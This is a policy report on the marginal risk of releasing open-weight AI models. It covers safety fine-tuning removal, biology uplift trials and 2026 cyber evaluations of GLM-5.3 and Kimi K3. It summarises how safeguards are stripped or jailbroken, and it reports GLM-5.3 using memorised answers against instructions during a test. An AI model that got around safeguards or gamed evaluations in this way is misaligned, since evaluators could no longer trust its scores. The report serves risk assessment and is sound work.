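| Area | Examples of unsolved problems | Families whose documentation mentions it |
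|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Which dangers filtering can prevent; how to filter many languages, images and video | 6 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | How to remove knowledge durably; how to stop a model using hazardous text it retrieves | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of altered models | Which alterations to test; how to test thousands of models | 1 of 10 |
| Staged deployment | How to give partial access without exposing the remaining weights | 0 of 10 |
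| Tracing models | How to mark a model so that the mark outlasts alteration; how to trace its descendants | 0 of 10 |

Only OpenAI reported testing an altered model, for gpt-oss. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't mention. Some of the six in the first row described safety fine-tuning but not filtering of the original training data. Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five areas, but the company helped write its risk framework more than a year later, so its practice may have changed.

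The lack of testing makes the other gaps harder to judge. A developer that tests only the model it publishes learns how that model behaves for users who don't modify it, but the people most likely to cause serious harm are also the most likely to modify it. Even tests of modified versions can't cover every possible change, and a safeguard that withstands one kind may fail against another.

Tracing models could partly replace the monitoring that a developer loses when weights are public. For instance, a mark in the weights might help investigators identify the model used in a fraud. But current marks can become undetectable after common changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision or merging two models. Researchers can also compare weights to see whether one model descends from another, but mapping all the models on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons.

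Casper and colleagues write that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes laborious. It is still unknown whether anyone can make them laborious enough. The researchers say that even an attack on a model that resists thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars if the attacker has the data.

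### Closed models fail too

The safeguards of closed models are far from secure. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial AI systems. Bengio and colleagues conclude that skilled people and automated methods can consistently get past the safeguards of leading models, though developers have greatly increased the effort this takes.

Customers can sometimes also alter closed models through online fine-tuning services, and researchers have removed a closed model's protections this way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites this as proof that the problem isn't limited to open weights, but adds that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. The developer of a closed model can inspect the customer's training data, test the altered model and shut it down.

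Such failures narrow the difference between open and closed models more for a person who needs one dangerous answer and has the skill to get it than for someone who wants thousands of answers or wants to run a long cyberattack. Each request to a closed service gives the company another chance to notice, and a way around the safeguards that works today may fail after the next update. Once someone has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, the change is permanent and anyone can copy the altered model.

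Theft is a more serious objection, because a thief who obtains a closed model's weights can use the model without any of the service's safeguards. In a 2024 report, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to attack the security of model weights. Weights have also leaked without any break-in. In early 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted its weights online for anyone to download. A year later Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

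A thief who publishes the weights has the same effect as an open release, except that nobody has prepared for it. A government that steals a model for its own use would have good reason to keep it secret, so ordinary criminals would still have to get past the company's safeguards. The risk of theft therefore weakens the case for closed weights much more when the feared attacker is a well-funded state than when it is a lone amateur. It also gives developers of closed models a reason to filter their training data, because that protection would remain in a stolen copy.

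## Marginal risk: judging what a release adds

Since anyone can strip most safeguards from published weights, a developer has to judge a release by the harm people could do with the unprotected model. They could do some of that harm anyway, with a search engine or a model that is already public. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating it, and NTIA later used the same idea in its report on open models.

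### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted the steps from threat modelling, in which computer security specialists work out who might attack a system and how. Their worked examples include fake sexual images of real people.

| Step | Question | Answer for fake sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
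| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open-weight models? | Photo editors have long made it possible, and users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images of women |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removals |
| Evidence of added risk | What do open-weight models change? | Users can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and unskilled people can then use the result; real cases have occurred |
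| Ease of new defences | Could society adapt? | The models run on phones, so nobody can withdraw them, but platforms can act against versions tailored to this use |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What does the verdict depend on? | People will keep misusing the models already released, even if later ones have better safeguards |

They concluded that open-weight image generators added considerable risk. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low as of early 2024. The same properties of open weights can therefore add much more risk for some threats than for others.

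Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies of misuse and found gaps in six. One of the six, from 2023, showed that a language model could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but it did not establish what the model added beyond the information already on the internet. Such a gap leaves the marginal risk unknown, though it doesn't make the study wrong.

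An assessment of marginal risk has to start by defining the attacker, because the same model can add a lot for one attacker and nothing for another. For example, a virologist may already know what a novice would need to ask the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave the attacker undefined, which makes their tests hard to compare, and proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing.

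Existing defences count only if they still work once the weights are public. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, applies this test to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Several of his defences against AI-assisted bioweapons depend on the company's control of its model, so they would not work for open weights. But companies that make DNA to order can still screen orders, whichever model the customer used.

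The framework alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it leaves out the benefits of a release and the downsides of withholding one, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

### Two extra successes in a hundred

Suppose, as an invented example, that 3% of attempts at a given attack succeed with existing tools and 5% would succeed with a new model. Releasing the model would then add two successes per 100 attempts.

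The number of attempts matters too. If the model also encouraged more people to try, raising the number of attempts to 200, ten would succeed, seven more than before. Studies that give volunteers a task measure only the success rate, so they can't detect an increase in attempts.

Now suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each release raises the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, or one extra success in every 500 attempts. Each increase looks negligible, but after the tenth the rate is 5%, and 100 attempts again produce two extra successes.

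A rule against adding more than one point would block the single large release, but it would allow all ten small ones if each developer compared its model with the one before. If every developer measured the increase from the original 3%, the rule would block the sixth small release, which would bring the total increase to 1.2 points.

No realistic trial could detect such small steps. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to distinguish 5% from 3%, and about 118,000 in each to distinguish 3.2% from 3%.

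### How the baseline decides the verdict

Even for a single release, the result depends on the baseline. The model with a 5% success rate, for example, can be compared with four baselines. The figures are again invented.

| Baseline | Success rate | Difference made by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search alone | 3% | +2 points |
| A closed model with working safeguards | 3.5% | +1.5 points |
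| The best open-weight model already public | 4.8% | +0.2 points |
| A closed model whose safeguards the attacker can get past | 6% | −1 point |

Comparing a model with internet search shows how much language models have changed the risk, while comparing it with the best open-weight model shows what one more release would change, given the earlier ones. If the choice is between publishing the weights and selling access, the closed model is the right comparison, but the result then depends on how well its safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards are effective.

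A developer that wants to publish a model has an obvious reason to prefer comparing it with other open-weight models. This comparison is also the easiest to make, because the developer can download its rivals' models and run the same tests on all of them.

### Early studies of biological risk

Biology is the main test of the framework because a successful attack could kill very many people and lack of expertise has been one of the obstacles to carrying one out. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies, from RAND and OpenAI, in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. OpenAI's 2024 trial had 100 participants, half of them experts and half students. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, describes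 the effect of GPT-4 in that trial as "at most mild".

Those results come from models that are now long out of date. In the same comparison, people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from 2025, scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

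### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing. This attacker could train an existing model further but not build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

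The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained it on biology with a web browser available. They compared this version with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. A separate version made for cyberattacks also performed below o3.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

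OpenAI based its decision on two questions, set out in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to High capability. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not done so. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights.

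This was a much harder test than checking whether the released model refuses, and it covered absolute as well as marginal risk. The comparison with other open-weight models was also cautious in one respect, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the rivals, which gave the altered gpt-oss an advantage. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and its attack used a fairly small training dataset and simple tools, so it may have been weaker than a determined group could manage. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without a clear jump at any one release, as in the example of ten small steps.

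### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

Test scores measure how well a model answers questions, but an attacker would also have to do the laboratory work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether models help novices do such work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the experiments.

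| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the first of the three | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. So few people finished that the main result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

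One interpretation is that text can't make up for a lack of laboratory skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations for SecureBio and RAND and found another cause. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them by hand. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the group with models had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them (about 21%) then succeeded. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate at the manual step could have been as high as 41%.

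The models had often given wrong advice about these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. The null result is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models used by novices, but weak evidence about the strongest models now available.

The effect is already much larger for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

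Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. If closed models gave such answers easily, releasing open-weight models of the same ability would have added less risk. Companies have since strengthened their filters, so open release may add more risk now.

Researchers disagree about how long the practical barrier will last. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. Automation could also replace some manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's smaller models wrote and ran a program that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. This was one routine procedure in a well-equipped laboratory, so it doesn't show that an amateur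 could automate a whole project.

### Beam and the moving baseline

In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its biological risk as "Limited", meaning it doesn't materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The company tested Beam alongside 12 such models. Beam came first, with 61%, on SecureBio's test of practical work with dangerous human pathogens. All 13 models beat the typical expert, which takes a score of 31%. Beam did less well on multi-step tasks with software tools, coming eleventh in two tests.

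The rating is reasonable by the company's chosen standard, since the next four models scored within a point of Beam on the pathogen test. The same score looks far more worrying when compared with a human expert's. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model scored no higher than other open-weight models on two pathogen tests but about as well as experts.

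Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one K3 user scored 56.

The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros support this to some extent, but the trial had no group without a model, so it can't show how much either one added. Beam's lower average may partly reflect refusals. On a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, more than all but one of the other models. An attacker could try to remove that behaviour through fine-tuning.

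Beam's baseline of 12 models included gpt-oss-120b. In 2025 OpenAI had to show that gpt-oss added little to the open-weight models of the time, and 15 months later it was part of the standard for Beam. Beam will presumably join the baseline for the next release.

The comparison with current models was still informative for Reflection AI's decision to release Beam. If it had withheld Beam, an attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.2, which scored 60.7% on the same pathogen test. But this comparison can't show whether the combined risk from all open-weight models has become too high. To assess that, researchers need to compare models against a fixed baseline, such as a group of people working without any model, and repeat the trial as models improve. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

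### Code, data and the pace of progress

The same steps lead to a different kind of answer for software. A library such as FlashAttention contains no hazardous knowledge, like instructions for an attack, but it lowers costs for everyone who trains or runs a model. If a library cut training costs by 20%, Olmo 3's $2.75 million run would cost $2.2 million, or the same budget would pay for 25% more training. Reflection AI's engineers tested the third and fourth versions of FlashAttention when preparing software for Beam, so academic code can contribute to the abilities of later open-weight models.

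Cheaper computing gives more help to attackers who need a lot of model output. If a serving system such as vLLM doubles the output of each chip, a fraudster who wants a million personalised messages saves money, while a person who needs a few answers about a pathogen saves almost nothing.

The marginal risk of releasing a dataset falls between that of releasing software and that of releasing weights. A copy of ordinary web pages adds little hazardous information, since the pages are already public, but a selected and labelled collection saves an attacker the work of finding and checking material. When Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss more dangerous, they took some of their training data from public biology benchmarks, including the WMDP questions that O'Brien and colleagues used to measure hazardous knowledge. Anyone who releases a safety test may therefore need to consider what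 a model could learn from it.

Some academics who work on safety may also worry about the pace of AI development as a whole. If society needs time to prepare for more capable models, research that makes training cheaper shortens that time, even if nobody misuses the result. On this view, a group choosing between a faster attention routine and a better method of detecting deception should count the acceleration as a drawback of the first project. It might also delay publication or share the work only with safety researchers.

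The usual reply is that companies would soon have built the same thing themselves. They have more engineers and chips, and they gain directly from every saving. The history of o1 and Tülu 3 partly supports this, and Meta could have trained Llama 3 without DPO, though at a higher cost.

Even if a company would soon have written an equivalent library itself, publication still helps it. If the company would have taken another year, it gets the savings a year earlier. Ten releases that each brought a level of ability forward by a month could together bring it forward by most of a year, though each research group would see only the month its own release contributed. The argument that companies would soon have written the software anyway is also weaker for small developers, who might never have done so. Academic releases may therefore do more to increase the number of capable developers than to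 speed up the leading ones, though nobody has measured either effect well.

Some developers of specialised biology models, which predict protein structures or design molecules, withhold part of their methods or data to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces an evaluation, built with SecureBio, that tests whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. As agents get better at this, withholding a tool offers less protection, so publishing it adds less risk.

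## Cyber-capable open models in 2026

Kapoor and colleagues' early 2024 judgment that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws is now out of date. In the second half of 2026, government institutes, a rival company and an independent testing firm measured the hacking ability of three Chinese open-weight models: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Several of these testers expressed the gap with closed models as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

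### How far behind?

To measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones, testers give them the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that did as well, and count the months between the two releases. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months.

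Because progress comes in jumps, a small difference in score can change the lag a lot. Suppose one closed model scores 30 in February and the next scores 50 in April. An open-weight model that scores 50 in August is four months behind. If it scores 49, it beats only the February model and is six months behind. An analyst who drew a straight line between the two closed models' scores would estimate that a model scoring 49 is 4.1 months behind.

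Others have made similar estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's cyber ability and overall ability separately with those of older American models. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 had a cyber lag of about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model, using a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also tracks general ability, as does Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), which uses benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis.

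| Estimate | Open-weight models | Cyber lag | General lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | – |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best since January 2026 | – | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | – |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | – |
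| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | – |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | About 3 months |

CAISI and Epoch AI probably disagree about GLM-5.3 because cyber ability jumped in April, four months before the model's release in August. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded, and neither model existed six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with those two models, which depends on the tests used. The two organisations also disagree about which lag is longer. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in cyber ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest that recent models are further behind in cyber ability.

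Raschka's figure is the lowest, but it concerns a newer model and a different set of skills, and he compares that model only with closed models that the public can use. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to vetted organisations, so a comparison that includes them can give a longer lag. AISI's own comparison is the only like-for-like one in the table, so the table doesn't show a steady narrowing from ten months to three. AISI warns that its July result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the April jump as quickly.

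### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI calls the lag preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. Anthropic planned for this in April by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, under a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on the Chinese model. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after the programme began.

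Finding a flaw protects users only after programmers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. In an experiment listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. For flaws like these, defenders have only the time between a fix's publication and its delivery to users, however far the open-weight model lags behind the leading models.

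A commentary in Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on tightening security in public and private systems. Even if that is right, a longer lag before criminals get these models still helps, because tightening security takes time.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers and judged it probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but it was well behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon test of how far a model gets towards a working exploit, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. It solved 39.3% of a set of difficult hacking-competition problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%.

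GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how the request was worded. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers added a published jailbreak. It refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks, which stated no malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI also met no refusals in its offensive-cyber tasks. An attacker could leave out the malicious purpose or fine-tune the model to stop refusing. CAISI did not remove the refusals, so its results are a lower bound on what a misuser could get from the model.

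Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices. V4-Pro got less far, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Claude, which matters to an attacker who has many targets and needs only a few successes.

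In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated network, called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines, and breaking into it completely takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human expert could finish in about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. The American models ran with their service-level safeguards switched off.

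K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. That calculation overstates the attacker's chance against a real company, where the first failed attempts might alert someone. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a way to complete the attack. CAISI and AISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

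K3 was much weaker at building exploits. The most capable models averaged full code execution on 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while K3 achieved it on none. So as of July, no open-weight model had demonstrated the ability that made Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work. The figures below come from its model card, *GLM-5.3*. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, identify the Anthropic model in the comparison as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

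| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

The models score nearly the same on CyberGym but very differently on the two harder tests. GLM-5.3 is clearly worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits, but just as clearly better than the earlier open-weight models.

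Part of GLM-5.3's lead over K3 on ExploitGym comes from speed. Z.ai adjusted the time limits to each model's usual speed, assuming 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3. If both wrote without pause, GLM-5.3 could produce about 828,000 tokens in two hours, and K3 would need almost six hours to produce as many. At roughly equal output, GLM-5.3 leads by 105 tasks to 70, compared with 105 to 36 in the two-hour row.

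GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its gains all came from post-training. In the model card, Z.ai describes the model's cyber ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had also let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another developer with enough chips and suitable practice tasks could have started similar training from them. This matters for judging releases because a test of GLM-5.2 as released could not have shown how close it was to GLM-5.3's ability.

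On 17 September CAISI published its own assessment, which described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute published one on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Chinese open AI GLM-5.3 more than doubles its predecessor's attack-code ability") reports that in the institute's first test, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings that controlled how the test software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, and Claude Opus 4.8, tested for comparison, scored 5.22.

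The corrected score is 52% of the maximum, close to Z.ai's figure of 54.4%. CAISI reported a higher score, about 9.8 out of 16, because it took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level, control over what the program executes, on eight flaws, and ran its own code on seven of them. Opus 4.8 reached that level on one flaw and GLM-5.2 on none. The full test cost an estimated $679. If the institute had published its first result, GLM-5.3 would have looked harmless and the capability lag would have looked much longer than it was.

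The institute cautions that it tested V8 alone, without a real browser's other defences, and that the flaws were already known, so the model may have seen fixes or exploits for them in training. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment partly addresses the first concern, since those exploits worked on actual browser releases. It doesn't fully address the second, because the fixes pointed to the flaws.

### Anthropic's report and Irregular's tests

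Anthropic published its report on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, as the percentages imply, chance could easily produce this difference, so the test doesn't show that either model is better. This is compatible with Z.ai's table, where GLM-5.3 was far behind, because the table compares it with the newer Mythos 5.

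Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increases what malicious attackers can do, but noted that defenders can use the model too.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells closed models that compete with cheaper open-weight ones, and restrictions on open release would hurt its rivals more than itself. Newsroom America (2026) describes a public dispute between Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, because it sells the chips that people need to run them. Z.ai, CAISI and the Japanese institute all measured a large improvement in GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits, so that finding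 doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. The bypass rates have less outside support, though the security firm Irregular met no refusals either.

Irregular tested models on longer attacks, in which they have to choose a route, move between machines and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. AISI had similarly found that GLM-5.2 was further behind in network attacks than in short tasks. AISI couldn't tell whether such a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

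Irregular also found reason to doubt some scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had relied on its memory of the original code (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In separate tests, it did so even when the instructions forbade it. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so this casts more doubt on claims about finding flaws in unfamiliar software than on comparisons between models.

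The marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3 was very different from that of releasing Beam. Reflection AI could cite several open-weight models that scored within a point of Beam on the main biology test, but Z.ai had no comparable models to cite for exploit building. K3, the best open-weight model in the official tests before GLM-5.3, had never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 did so on seven flaws. The release therefore added a substantial ability, even by the baseline most favourable to developers.

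### Lambert's reply and the evidence since

Nathan Lambert replied to Anthropic on 6 October. According to Blanco's summary, he argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics made a similar argument when GPT-5.5 came out without visible harm. GPT-5.5's release is a poor guide to the risks of open models, because OpenAI could filter requests and close accounts.

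How much the silence proves depends on how likely an attack was to become public. The victim has to notice it and disclose it, and investigators have to work out which model the attacker used. Suppose the chances of these within a month are 60%, 50% and 10% (invented figures). The chance that any one attack becomes publicly linked to GLM-5.3 is then

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03.

With ten attacks, the chance of hearing about none is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. With a hundred, it is about 5%. On these assumptions, Lambert's observation is good evidence against a wave of hundreds of serious attacks, but hardly any evidence against ten.

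The last of the three chances is probably the lowest for open-weight models. Anthropic could describe criminals and spies using Claude because their requests passed through its service. No provider records the requests sent to a model on an attacker's own machine. Public reports would therefore include more attacks with closed models even if attackers preferred open ones. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private use could also change how criminal groups work, with each person directing a team of AI agents through several stages of a break-in. Groups need time to reorganise like that, and a month may not be enough.

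Later in October, researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws, including one named PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform for storing code. People began to speak of "Black October". On 25 October, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) and his colleague Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong about open-weight models. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert wrote that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He was cautious about a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of thefts, and he saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

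These events are evidence more about AI and security in general than about open weights. A defender may have found a disclosed flaw first, perhaps with a closed model. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, put the Binance loss at $6.34 billion and list breaches at the password manager 1Password and several software companies. They link no item on their list to an open-weight model, and some items, such as flights grounded after a router upgrade, were not attacks.

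The most direct evidence is thin. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers who took over other people's cloud machines and ran open-weight models on them, according to 日本時事新聞. The newspaper does not say which models they used or what damage followed. The reports weaken the reassurance that only well-resourced groups can afford to run very large models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs data-centre chips, but an attacker who steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it. Such cases are easier to discover than most misuse, because the machine's owner can find the model on it.

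## Safety arguments for open release

Capable open-weight models help people who study or defend computer systems as well as people who attack them. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations argued in a published letter that openness could make AI safer. They said it lets researchers examine models, gives defenders abilities comparable to attackers', keeps a few companies from controlling AI, and lets many outsiders find faults, as happens with open-source software.

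### The July 2026 letter

The letter appeared while officials in Washington were considering restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that reports of a renewed push to ban Chinese models had come out four days earlier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the campaign and promoted the letter in his first post on X, although *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with coordinating it.

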